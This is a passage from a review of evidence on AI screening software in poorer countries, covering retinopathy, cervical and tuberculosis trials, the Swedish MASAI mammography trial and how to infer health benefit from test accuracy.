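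The paper's counts fit a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 99.6% for detecting retinopathy. Its summary gives the sensitivity as 99.6%, which cannot be right because the software reported retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189. The two figures were almost certainly swapped. The figures for referable disease, 78.9% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity, agree with the counts. The software detected only about a quarter of the 34 eyes with swelling at the centre of the retina, which can destroy the vision needed for reading.

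The graders could not read 50 of the 686 eyes (7.3%), and 21 of the 50 had cataracts. The software called only four eyes unreadable. It therefore gave a result for at least 46 eyes that the graders could not read, and there is no reference grade to check those results against. A person whose cataract blocks the camera needs to see an eye doctor anyway, so a negative result from the software does harm even if the retina is healthy.

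Agreement between the software and the graders on retinopathy rose from no better than chance in the first month to 0.71 in the fifth, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Duggal and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to better photographs as the optometrist gained experience. A single accuracy figure averages over this change, and a new optometrist could reverse the improvement, which is a reason to keep checking after installation. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) did so in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, using about 1% of patients' photographs from 45 sites.

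In Moga, getting people to follow up on referrals was a bigger problem than accuracy. The team referred 64 people, reached 28 of them by telephone a month later, and learned that nine had acted on the advice. Five of the nine had gone to places with no eye care. The most common reason for not going was the harvest.

The other Indian evaluation from 2025 produced much better results under easier conditions. In *Artificial intelligence for advancing eye care in resource-poor settings*, Chawla, Karkhanis and colleagues (2025) tested MadhuNetrAI, which the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in Delhi and the non-profit Wadhwani AI developed.

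| | Moga health centre | MadhuNetrAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 343 patients, as they attended | 1,078 stored images |
| Reference standard | Two graders and a senior specialist | Two ophthalmologists and an adjudicator |
| Sensitivity, referable disease | 78.9% | 93.2% |
| Specificity, referable disease | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Unreadable | 7.3% of eyes (graders), 0.5% (software) | No figure in the abstract |

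The two studies cannot establish whether MadhuNetrAI is the better product. Its study used images from AIIMS and a public collection, not from a clinic like the one in Moga, and its developers took part in the evaluation. Chawla and colleagues call for clinical trials across different populations and image qualities. Wadhwani AI says on its website that its retinal software has been screening patients in nine states since October 2024, and reports accuracy of 96% and 97% in an AIIMS evaluation, both higher than the published figures.

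### Photographs of the cervix

Most poorer countries screen for cervical cancer by eye. A nurse wipes the cervix with dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and looks for patches that turn white, which may be precancer, abnormal tissue that can become cancer if untreated. Nurses disagree widely about what they see. Software called automated visual evaluation reads a photograph of the cervix instead. In 2019 its developers reported a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 84% on stored images from Costa Rica. A small team of highly trained nurses had taken those images with a specialised film camera that is no longer made.

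Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues (2024), in *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images*, tested the idea in eight public clinics in Zambia, where nurses used cheap phones to photograph 8,204 women. Sensitivity fell to 85%, with a specificity of 86%. These numbers are too high, because the researchers removed out-of-focus images and tested the software on women from the same study that had supplied its training images. They also took biopsies only when the nurses saw something suspicious and counted every other woman as healthy, which is verification bias again. Hu and colleagues call their sensitivity "likely inflated", and say that a follow-up study with biopsies for all women who test positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of nearly all cervical cancer, points to a lower figure.

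The Zambian study compares its 85% with the 66% that WHO gives for nurses working by eye. The comparison is weak because the two figures come from different women, and only the 85% depends on nurses having spotted the lesion first.

Changing the phone model reduced accuracy more than any other factor measured. The area under the curve was 0.91 on the phone model used for the training images and 0.79 on another model from the same manufacturer. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, found the same pattern with a related program and images from six countries. The program performed well on images from a new country but poorly on images from a new camera. After they retrained it with images of 350 women from the new phone, it still put 27.8% of test cases in the wrong one of three categories, though it rarely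 mistook a normal cervix for precancer or the reverse. Phone models stay on sale for only a few years, so a screening programme would have to repeat this work regularly or buy a dedicated camera.

Desai and colleagues put the prevalence of precancer at about 1% of women in a general population. At that rate, only 6% of the women flagged by software with Hu and colleagues' accuracy would have precancer, and the 2019 figures give the same result. Desai and colleagues therefore recommend testing women for HPV first and using the software only on those who test positive, among whom precancer is several times as common.

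The largest field study so far follows that plan. DeSanjosé's *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (2026) reports on 50,450 women in nine countries who collected their own samples for an HPV test that also identifies the virus type. Staff referred every HPV-positive woman for photographs and a biopsy regardless of the software's result, which removes the main flaw of the Zambian design. The risk of advanced precancer or cancer ranged from 1.8% in women with the least dangerous virus types and a normal software reading to 42.6% in women with HIV, the most dangerous type and a severe reading. *Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy* (Befano, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues, 2025) had reported consistent results from the first 1,832 HPV-positive women.

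This is good evidence that virus type and software together can rank women by risk, but it supports a narrower claim than the one made in 2019. The range from 1.8% to 42.6% reflects virus type and HIV as well as the software. DeSanjosé gives no sensitivity or specificity, so the result can't be compared with the original 97.7%. Complete data exist for 7,535 HPV-positive women, although the reported infection rates imply more than 13,000. If the women without complete data differ from the rest, the risk estimates could change.

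Women who test negative still rarely have a biopsy in these studies. To address this, a trial in El Salvador, whose registry entry Syfrah reproduces, also sends 5% of the women who are negative on all three tests (the HPV test, the nurse's inspection and the software) for a specialist examination. If the trial is large enough, its investigators can use that sample to estimate how many cases all three tests miss.

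## Randomised trials of screening with software

An accuracy study ends once the researchers know who had the disease, whereas a randomised trial can also count who started treatment, attended the eye clinic or died. Few investigators have run randomised trials of screening software, and most of them randomised only a step within screening, such as whether a clinic had the software, how soon patients heard their result, or how many radiologists read each mammogram. No trial with results has compared deaths between people invited to software-read screening and people left to usual care.

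### Time to treatment in Malawi

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports the PROSPECT trial, which tested triage in 1,462 adults who came to a health centre in Blantyre, Malawi, with a cough. The trial randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received the clinic's usual care. Staff offered the second group an HIV test and help starting HIV treatment, and offered the third the same HIV service plus a chest X-ray, which CAD4TB version 5 scored on the spot. Anyone whose X-ray scored 45 or more out of 100 gave sputum for an Xpert test.

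| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and software-read X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment by day 56 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days to treatment, among those treated | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated tuberculosis at day 56 | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Deaths by day 56 | 3 of 420 | 3 of 450 | 4 of 450 |
| Extra cost per person | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |

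The main outcome was time to treatment. People in the X-ray group started treatment at 2.86 times the rate of people in usual care (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87), but the X-ray group also had the HIV service. Comparing the X-ray group with the group that had HIV testing alone isolates the effect of the X-ray, the software and the sputum test. The ratio in that comparison was 1.89 (0.80 to 4.46), which is compatible with no effect. The medians of 1 day and 11 days are weak evidence because they describe 15 people in one group and five in another.

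MacPherson and colleagues had planned for 17% of patients to start tuberculosis treatment, or about 80 in each group, but only 28 did in the whole trial. They suspect that HIV treatment and earlier tuberculosis campaigns had already reduced the disease in Blantyre.

The case counts are small and also hard to explain. Randomisation should have put roughly as many people with tuberculosis in each group, but by day 56 the X-ray group had 17 known cases, counting both treated and previously undiagnosed cases, and the usual-care group had seven. If the software had simply found people whom usual care missed, the sputum tests on day 56 should have found about ten more cases in the usual-care group than they did. MacPherson and colleagues think chance may explain the difference. Some of the extra patients may also have had a false-positive Xpert result, and some untreated cases may have been among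 the people who never came back.

The X-ray did poorly on cost-effectiveness. HIV testing alone cost about $900 for each quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health) gained over usual care. Adding the X-ray raised this to about $4,600, because it added $16 a person with no measurable gain in quality of life. Malawi's income per head was about $400 a year, and the X-ray strategy had no chance of being cost-effective even at three times that figure. Its true value is probably higher, because eight weeks is too short to count a death prevented the following year or an infection that a patient did not pass on. The threshold was also a problem, because 305 of the 448 people with an X-ray were sent for a sputum test. MacPherson and colleagues point out that about as many would have been sent if staff had followed Malawi's national guidelines.

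### More treatment without fewer deaths

The CASTLE trial enrolled 415 adults with HIV who had just been admitted to Zomba Central Hospital in Malawi, a quarter of whom died within eight weeks. Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan*, randomised days instead of patients. Everyone admitted on a given day received either usual care or usual care plus a software-read X-ray and two urine tests for a fragment of the tuberculosis bacterium. This suited a ward where doctors see all the new patients on one morning round.

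Of the 207 patients seen on days with extra tests, 46 (22.2%) started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 24 of 208 (11.5%) on the other days. Fifty-four patients died in the first group and 52 in the second. The hazard ratio for death was 1.05 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.53), so the results are compatible with a fall of about a quarter in the hazard of death or a rise of about half.

The software's effect cannot be separated from that of the urine tests, because no group had the X-ray without them. Burke and colleagues attribute the extra treatment mainly to one of the urine tests, which Malawi's guidelines already recommended for these patients. Staff used it on 97% of patients in the group with extra tests and 39% in usual care. The benefit may therefore have come largely from following the existing guidelines more consistently.

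It is also unclear how many of the extra 22 patients had tuberculosis. Sputum cultures taken on admission grew the bacterium in four patients in each group, but only about half the patients gave a sample, and tuberculosis in people with advanced HIV is often outside the lungs.

The number of people who start treatment is hard to interpret as a trial outcome because it counts those treated without laboratory confirmation as successes too. XACT-TB, a third Malawian trial, enrolled 640 people with HIV and a cough, and randomised them both to an X-ray or none and to an older or newer version of the Xpert test. Software scored the X-rays, but clinicians did not use its report, so the trial tests X-rays and not software. *Utility of Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra and digital chest radiography* (Mukoka, Twabi and colleagues, 2022) reports that 51 of 319 people in the X-ray groups had started treatment by day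 56, compared with 42 of 321 in the others, a difference that chance could explain. About half of the 51 had no laboratory confirmation, compared with a fifth of the 42.

### Cases found and their cost in Lesotho and South Africa

TB TRIAGE+, the largest tuberculosis trial of this software to have reported results, X-rayed 20,023 adults in 182 villages in Lesotho and three neighbourhoods in South Africa, whether or not they had symptoms. In *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing whom to test by applying both to every person, rather than assigning people to different groups. They call this a paired screen-positive design.

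The simpler approach required an Xpert Ultra sputum test for anyone whose CAD4TB score was above a threshold. The other approach added a blood test for CRP, a marker of inflammation, in the hope of using fewer expensive sputum tests. People with very high scores went straight to the sputum test, while those with middling scores needed it only if their CRP was above 5 milligrams per litre. Everyone selected by either approach gave sputum, and the team then worked out which cases each approach would have found.

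| | Blood-test approach found it | Blood-test approach missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone found it | 56 | 13 |
| Software alone missed it | 4 | – |

Software alone therefore found 69 of the 73 cases and the blood-test approach found 60. The empty cell is for people whom both approaches cleared. They gave no sputum, so nobody knows how many of them had tuberculosis, and the sensitivity of each approach is unknown. The ratio of the two sensitivities is still measurable, because if N people had the disease, the sensitivities are 69/N and 60/N, and the ratio is 60/69, or 0.87, whatever N is.

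The design needs far fewer people than a trial with separate groups. Splitting the 20,000 adults into two groups would have been expected to give about 35 cases in one and 30 in the other, and chance easily produces a gap of that size. Because both approaches were applied to the same people, the 56 cases found by both cancel out, and the comparison depends only on the 17 found by one approach alone.

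Reither and colleagues aimed to show that the blood-test approach was non-inferior, or worse by no more than a preset margin of ten percentage points in the share of cases found. The difference was 12.3 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 23.0, so it did not meet this standard. The approach saved about 1,700 sputum tests but required about 6,600 blood tests and cost more overall.

Finding one case cost $5,454 with software alone and $7,486 with the blood test added, a difference of 37%. The comparison slightly favours software alone, because its case count includes three people whose blood-test results were missing. If the blood-test approach had also found those three, the difference would have been about 31%. Giving everyone a sputum test would have found more cases, at an estimated $6,961 each.

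The $5,454 is the cost per case found, but some of these people would have gone to a clinic within months without screening. If clinics would have diagnosed half of them soon enough to make no difference, each remaining case would have cost nearly $11,000. Measuring the real share would require an unscreened comparison group, which the trial did not have. The result therefore helps a ministry that has already decided to screen choose whether to buy CRP tests, but it does not help a ministry decide whether to screen.

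The team followed people after diagnosis. Of 78 people with confirmed tuberculosis at enrolment, 70 were on treatment at day 56, a much better rate than for the retinal referrals in Moga. But Reither and colleagues note that the design does not allow the approaches to be compared on what happened after diagnosis, since most cases belong to both.

The trial also missed 11,618 of the 32,083 adults in the households because they were not at home. More than half of them were men, who tend to have more tuberculosis than women. A trial that randomised whole villages would have counted illness and deaths among these people too. The X-ray equipment again affected the results. Even after the team reset the thresholds for each country's machines, 30% of people in Lesotho scored high enough for a sputum test, compared with 9% in South Africa, and each case cost about $1,200 more to find in Lesotho.

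### Tuberculosis trials still to report

CHASE-TB, the cluster-randomised trial in Uganda from which Sung and colleagues took their data on thresholds, is much larger. BiotechHunter's *Clinic-based Versus Hotspot-focused Active TB Case Finding* gives a target of 150,000 people and a completion date of January 2027. Software reads the X-rays in both arms, so comparing them will show where to put the tents but won't measure the effect of the software.

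A trial in southern Viet Nam comes closer to isolating the software's effect. It randomised 80 community screening events with 23,835 people. At half the events a radiologist read every X-ray, and at the other half Lunit's software first removed the images it scored as clearly normal. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of CAD-based Triage for CXR Interpretation During TB Screening* lists the trial as completed but gives no results. In an earlier test on old images, the same arrangement cut the radiologists' work by 69% and tuberculosis detection by only 0.2%.

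The investigators chose the size of the Vietnamese trial to detect a fall from 17.8% to 12.4% in the share of X-rays called abnormal. The trial is probably too small to rule out a worrying drop in the number of tuberculosis cases found. If screening finds tuberculosis in five people per 1,000, each half of the trial would have about 60 cases, and a drop of ten would be hard to tell from chance.

Two other trials measure diagnosis or reading. In Yichang, China, investigators are randomising township health centres to read symptomatic patients' X-rays with or without software. FindATrial's *Using an AI-assisted chest X-ray to find tuberculosis faster in primary care* lists the main outcomes as cases found and time to diagnosis, and ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection Chest X-Ray Screening* gives a target of 22,000 people. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation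 in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Brazil in which nine cities start without the software and switch to it month by month in random order. The main outcome is how often general practitioners agree with chest radiologists, so the trial measures accuracy and will not show whether patients recover sooner.

### Whether a faster result brings faster care

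Software can give a result while the patient is still in the room. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake* (Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Rwanda that tested whether this makes people more likely to go to the eye clinic. The trial used software to screen people with diabetes at four facilities and randomised the 275 people the software flagged. Half got the result at once, and the other half got it three to five days later, after human graders had read the photographs.

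Within 30 days of hearing their result, 70 of the 136 people who received it immediately had gone to the eye clinic (51.5%), compared with 55 of the 139 who received it later (39.6%). The gain of 12 percentage points is useful, but its confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 24 points. The software had flagged everyone in both groups, so the groups differed in how long they waited for the result. A trained grader in the same clinic might have done as well, if the country had one available. Nearly half of the people with an immediate result did not go to the eye clinic, and the trial did not measure whether those who went kept more of their sight.

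In the United States, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 young people with diabetes to an eye examination read by software during their diabetes appointment or to a referral to an eye doctor. All of the first group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. This is strong evidence that people accept a test that requires no second trip. The evidence on follow-up is weaker. Of the 25 people the software flagged, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye doctor, and the paper compares this with the 22%. But the 25 had just been told that something was wrong, which most of the comparison group had not.

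A Bangladeshi trial measured the clinic's output instead of attendance (Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*). It randomised clinic days, and a specialist's clinic completed the care of 1.59 patients with diabetes an hour with the software, compared with 1.14 without it. That could shorten queues where specialists are few, provided the software does not send home people who need treatment.

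The English trial LungIMPACT shows that reading images sooner does not necessarily lead to earlier scans or diagnoses. It included 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had requested, so it was not a screening trial. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious images to the front of the radiologists' queue. Radiologists reported sooner, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. But Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, found that the median time to a CT scan was 53 days both with and without the software. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis with the software and 46 days without it, and the stage of their cancers did not differ.

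The Rwandan and English results together suggest finding out which delay is longest before buying software to shorten one. In Rwanda, part of the delay was in telling patients their results, and removing that part helped.

### Interval cancers in Sweden

MASAI is the largest of these trials and the only one to report an outcome close to missed disease in a working screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas for them.

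The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, including those diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. Some are tumours that the readers missed, and others are fast-growing tumours that appeared after the screen. This measure avoids much of the problem with counting detected cancers, because finding harmless tumours does not lower the interval cancer rate.

Women screened with the software had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The ratio is 0.88, an estimated reduction of 12%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with both a reduction of a third and an increase of nearly a fifth. The trial does not show that the software reduces interval cancers.

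The investigators set out to show non-inferiority. They had decided in advance to accept the software if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The top of the interval is an increase of 18%, so the software passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

Whether a 20% margin is reasonable is a judgement about what women get in return. It allows up to 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 350 in a programme that screens a million. In return, radiologists have fewer images to read, which matters in a service that cannot fill its posts. The most likely result is also somewhat better than the old reading, rather than 18% worse. This seems a fair exchange for Sweden, but a programme with no shortage of radiologists would have less reason to accept it.

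### The extra cancers

Screening also found more cancers in the software group. Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening as a proportion of those cancers and interval cancers combined. It was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it. The number found at screening can be calculated from these figures and the interval cancer rates.

| Cancers per 1,000 women | Software-supported reading | Double reading | Difference |
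|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | +1.4 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 | −0.21 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.7 | +1.2 |

Interval cancers fell by 0.21 per 1,000. They would have fallen by 1.4 per 1,000 if every extra cancer would otherwise have surfaced before the next screen. Apart from chance differences between the two groups, the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 must be cancers that would not have surfaced within the interval.

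The next round of screening would have found some of these cancers. For those women, the software brought the diagnosis forward by about two years, which may mean a smaller operation or a better chance of survival. Others would have caused symptoms only many years later, and the rest are overdiagnosed. The trial's figures cannot be used to split the 1.2 among these groups, because an excess of diagnoses two years after a screen includes both lead time and overdiagnosis.

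The same doubt applies to sensitivity. If all 1.4 extra cancers were harmless and the software prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, most of the way to the reported 80.5%.

Two findings count against the most pessimistic reading. The gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, not in cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which are more likely to be harmless. The software group also had fewer interval cancers of the worrying kinds, both those larger than about two centimetres (38 against 48) and those of types other than luminal A, the slowest-growing type (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively, without a formal test, and chance could explain much of the differences of 10 and 16 women.

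The next screening rounds would help to settle this, if both groups then have the same kind of reading. Cancers that the software had only found earlier would be missing from those rounds, so the two groups' totals should converge.

### Using the Swedish result where no screening exists

MASAI compared two ways of running an existing breast screening programme. Every woman in the trial had a mammogram, at least one radiologist read each image, and hospitals were ready to take biopsies and operate. A ministry with no breast screening is choosing between a new programme and none, and the trial had no unscreened group to represent its present situation.

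Older trials showed that mammography with human readers reduces deaths, and MASAI shows that software-supported reading is about as good as reading by two radiologists. These results do not establish that software would bring the benefit of mammography to countries without radiologists. In MASAI, the software reduced the number of readings, but a radiologist still made the decision on every mammogram. A programme in which software alone decides who is recalled would be using a different method from the one the trial tested.

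The radiologists' skill also affects how many healthy women the programme sends for further tests. Specificity in MASAI was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women had a false alarm. Around 30% of the women recalled had cancer. With the same specificity, about 12% of recalled women would have cancer in a population with a third as many detectable cancers. Radiologists new to screening are unlikely to match that specificity at first, and those in the Belarusian pilot did not.

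Equipment adds another uncertainty, because the same threshold can flag far more images from one maker's machines than from another's. However, Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, which gives some reason to expect the software to work in a younger population with denser breasts.

A country that copied the Swedish method without cancer records like Sweden's would also have trouble checking whether it worked. Investigators can count interval cancers only if someone records every breast cancer in the population and links each one to the woman's last screen. Where many women with breast cancer never reach a hospital that reports its diagnoses, a programme would record few interval cancers however many its software missed.

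The result applies best to countries whose screening programmes already use two readers and are running short of them. Elsewhere, it supports only the claim that giving competent radiologists this kind of software probably does not make their reading much worse.

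## Inferring health benefit from accuracy when no trial exists

When no screening trial exists, a health ministry can still make a case for benefit by combining studies of how accurately the software detects a disease with trials of treating that disease or trials of an older test. This approach is called linked evidence.

Agencies that advise health services disagree about how far to trust linked evidence. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, a review of their methods guides, found that bodies in England, the United States, Australia and the Netherlands use it. Those in Germany and Sweden rely mainly on studies that measure health directly, and the German institute commissions such studies when none exist. An assessor can link accuracy to health benefit with a written argument, a method Australia's committee explains in detail, or with a mathematical model.

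### When accuracy is enough

Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes set out the main condition for this inference in *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?* (2006). Suppose trials have shown that treating cases found by an older test helps people live longer. If a new test finds the same cases, treatment should help just as much, because a patient's response to a drug does not depend on which test found the disease. Researchers then need to show only that the new test is as sensitive and has some other advantage, such as a lower price or fewer false alarms.

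If a new test finds cases that the old test misses, the existing treatment trials did not include people like these. Their disease may be milder, so treatment may help them less while causing the same side effects. Lord, Irwig and Simes concluded that researchers then need a trial of treatment in these people, unless earlier trials show that treatment works about equally well across the range of disease severity.

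Two tests with equal sensitivity may find different cases. If a radiologist and a program each find 80 of 100 cancers, they may have as few as 60 in common, and the 20 found only by the program could be slower-growing than the 20 found only by the radiologist. A study has to run both on the same images and describe the cancers that only one of them found.

CT finds a milder range of blood clots in the lung than the older scan does, so the harms of treating the extra patients may outweigh the benefits, as Staub, Lord and colleagues point out in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*. Breast MRI raises a similar doubt because it finds areas of cancer that mammograms miss, and some women then have more extensive surgery. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) would want evidence that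 these women are at higher risk of the cancer returning and that more surgery reduces that risk as much for them as for others.

Bowel cancer screening is a more successful case. Trials had shown that an older chemical test for blood in stool reduces deaths. Health services then replaced it with an antibody-based test without a trial of whether the new test reduced deaths, partly because more people take it and a positive result is more likely to mean cancer or an advanced growth. The review *Considerations for Evaluating the Introduction of New Cancer Screening Technology* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2022) cites a French study that found far fewer interval cancers after the switch. This supports inferring a health benefit from accuracy, because at least some of the extra cancers the new test found would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next test.

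### Replacing, preceding or supplementing a test

A new test's accuracy matters only in comparison with what a health service already does. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) therefore distinguishes between tests that replace an existing test, come before it or follow it, because each role needs a different study.

Software that reads X-rays instead of a radiologist is a replacement test. Ideally, researchers have the software and a radiologist read the same images, and check every person against the reference standard. If that costs too much, they can check only people whom either reader flags, as TB TRIAGE+ did when it compared two approaches in Lesotho and South Africa.

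Software used to decide who gives sputum comes before the existing test, a role that Bossuyt and colleagues call triage whether or not the person has symptoms. The danger is that the software clears people whom the sputum test would have caught. In an efficient study, everyone gets both tests, and only people whom the software clears and the sputum test flags get the reference standard.

Software that rereads mammograms a radiologist has cleared is an addition to existing screening, so researchers can count the extra cancers and extra false alarms by following up only the women it flags. But the radiologist missed every one of those extra cancers, so the doubt raised by Lord, Irwig and Simes, that treatment may not help newly detectable cases as much as those already being found, applies most strongly here.

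None of these roles fits a district with no screening, because the ministry is adding a whole programme. UK NSC (2023) guidance is that researchers proposing a whole programme should include an unscreened group, usually in a randomised trial, partly because treatment may work differently in people without symptoms.

### Randomising a change within a programme

Countries that already screen can avoid much of this uncertainty. *Assessment of changes to screening programmes* (Bell and colleagues, 2015) argues that randomised trials within the programme are the best way to assess a change. For example, a programme with 40 clinics could install new software in 20 chosen at random. The programme already invites people and records their diagnoses, so the trial would cost much less than one that had to build a screening service first.

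Comparing results before and after the change can mislead. The disease may have become more or less common in the meantime, and Farber and colleagues note that false positives often rise at first while staff get used to a new technology. If a lottery decides which clinics get the tool, both groups of clinics share the same background trends.

For cancer, Farber and colleagues propose comparing the change in cancers found at screening with the change in interval cancers. When screening finds more cancers, a fall in interval cancers means that some of the extra cases were clinically important. If interval cancers stay level, overdiagnosis or a longer lead time is the likelier explanation. An Italian randomised trial of three-dimensional mammography found more cancers at screening but no fall in interval cancers. Lehman and colleagues compared the same two rates for an earlier generation of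 computer-aided detection in mammography and concluded that it brought no clinical benefit. The MASAI result lies between these patterns, because interval cancers fell by an amount small enough to be chance.

### The chain as a calculation

Where nobody has run such a trial, an assessor can write the steps between a screening van and better health as a product:

Health gain = people screened × prevalence × share detected × share confirmed × share treated × benefit per person treated − harms

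Each share applies only to the people who got through the step before. In the district of 100,000 people, 500 have tuberculosis, and we assume that treating ten people prevents one death. The ministry replaces its software with a more sensitive product. In the last column, the clinics cannot cope with the extra patients, and the share who start treatment falls from 90% to 70%.

| | Old software | New software | New software, fewer treated |
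|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| People with tuberculosis flagged | 400 | 450 | 450 |
| Confirmed (85%) | 340 | 383 | 383 |
| Share of these treated | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Treated | 306 | 344 | 268 |
| Deaths prevented | 31 | 34 | 27 |

The better software leads to 38 more patients being treated, but the fall in uptake leads to 77 fewer, so the ministry would have done better to keep the old software. The new software increases the number of patients treated only if uptake stays above 80%.

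The table also favours the new software because it assumes that every patient benefits equally from treatment. If the 38 extra patients had milder disease, and treating 40 such patients prevented one death, the new software would save about one more life rather than four.

A screening programme that loses patients along the way loses its benefits but keeps most of its harms, because all the benefit comes at the end of the chain and much of the harm comes near the start. With a specificity of 70%, the software would send 29,850 healthy people for a sputum test in all three columns, and each would bear the worry and lost time whether or not the clinic had drugs.

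### Retinopathy: good treatment trials and an untested programme

The case for retinal screening rests on two American trials of laser treatment. In the 1970s, the Diabetic Retinopathy Study enrolled more than 1,700 people with advanced disease and treated one randomly chosen eye in each person. Within two years, about 16% of the untreated eyes had lost nearly all useful vision, compared with about 6% of the treated ones. The Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study enrolled 3,711 people and found that laser treatment halved the three-year risk of moderate vision loss from swelling at the centre of the retina, from 24% to 12%.

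Retinal screening seems never to have had a randomised trial, and once laser treatment had worked so well, few doctors would have agreed to leave a group unexamined. The linked evidence for screening is still fairly strong, because the disease is visible in photographs long before it destroys sight, and the untreated eyes in the laser trials showed what happens without treatment.

The inference from accuracy to health benefit is weaker for early disease. The second trial also tested early laser treatment across the whole retina in eyes with less advanced disease. Over five years, severe vision loss occurred in 2.6% of eyes treated early and 3.7% of eyes treated only if the disease became advanced. Early treatment therefore prevented severe vision loss in about one eye in 100 over five years, compared with about ten in 100 over two years when the disease was already advanced. Software usually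 flags "referable" disease, which includes many people who need monitoring but not yet laser treatment. They benefit only if they keep returning for examinations, so the inference requires another assumption for every year of follow-up.

The Indian field results show how much the steps after detection matter. In Moga, the software detected 79% of referable disease, but only four of the 28 referred people the team could reach had gone to a place that offers eye care. At those rates, 11 of every 100 people with referable disease would see an eye doctor. Software with the 93% sensitivity published for MadhuNetrAI would raise that to 13. Keeping the Moga software but increasing attendance to about 52%, the rate among Rwandan patients who got their results immediately, would raise it to 41. The Moga attendance rate comes from only 28 people, but the true rate would have to be several times higher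 before better software helped more than better attendance.

### Tuberculosis: a trial of screening without the software

Unlike retinopathy, tuberculosis has a randomised comparison of screening with no screening. *Community-wide screening for tuberculosis in a high-prevalence setting* (Marks, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Ca Mau province, Viet Nam. In 60 communities, staff visited every household once a year for three years and asked everyone aged 15 and over for sputum, regardless of symptoms. In 60 others, people went to government clinics when they felt ill, as NEJM Journal Watch describes. In the fourth year, the investigators tested for tuberculosis in both groups.

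After the programme ended, the disease was found in 126 people per 100,000 in the screened communities and 226 in the others, a reduction of 44% (95% confidence interval 22% to 60%). This measures health much more directly than the number of cases the programme found, because it records how many people were still ill.

The comparison group changed the result considerably. Prevalence in the screened communities was 389 per 100,000 in the first year, and a study without a comparison group would have reported a 68% fall from that level. Some of that fall probably came from other changes in the province that affected both groups.

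The earlier ZAMSTAR trial, in 24 communities in Zambia and South Africa, found no clear effect. Its staff raised awareness of tuberculosis and set up places where people could leave sputum samples. After the programme, tuberculosis affected 1,485 people per 100,000 in communities with the service and 1,277 in those without it, according to the systematic review *Community-based active case-finding interventions for tuberculosis*. The PopART trial, which ended in 2018 in the same two countries, combined HIV testing with questions about tuberculosis symptoms at home. It also found no reduction in tuberculosis.

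*Scoping review of community-wide screening to break the chain of TB transmission* (Horsburgh, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) compares these trials with five other programmes. The last column below shows the number of cases found in each trial's communities during the trial, including those diagnosed at clinics, divided by the number of people who had the disease at the start.

| Trial | Who gave sputum | Population screened | Prevalence ratio | Cases found ÷ cases at start |
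|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZAMSTAR | People who came to leave a sample | 7% | 1.09 (0.86–1.40) | 83% |
| PopART | People with symptoms or a patient at home | 60% | 1.14 (0.67–1.95) | 69% |
| Viet Nam | Everyone who could produce it | 80% a year | 0.56 (0.40–0.78) | 204% |

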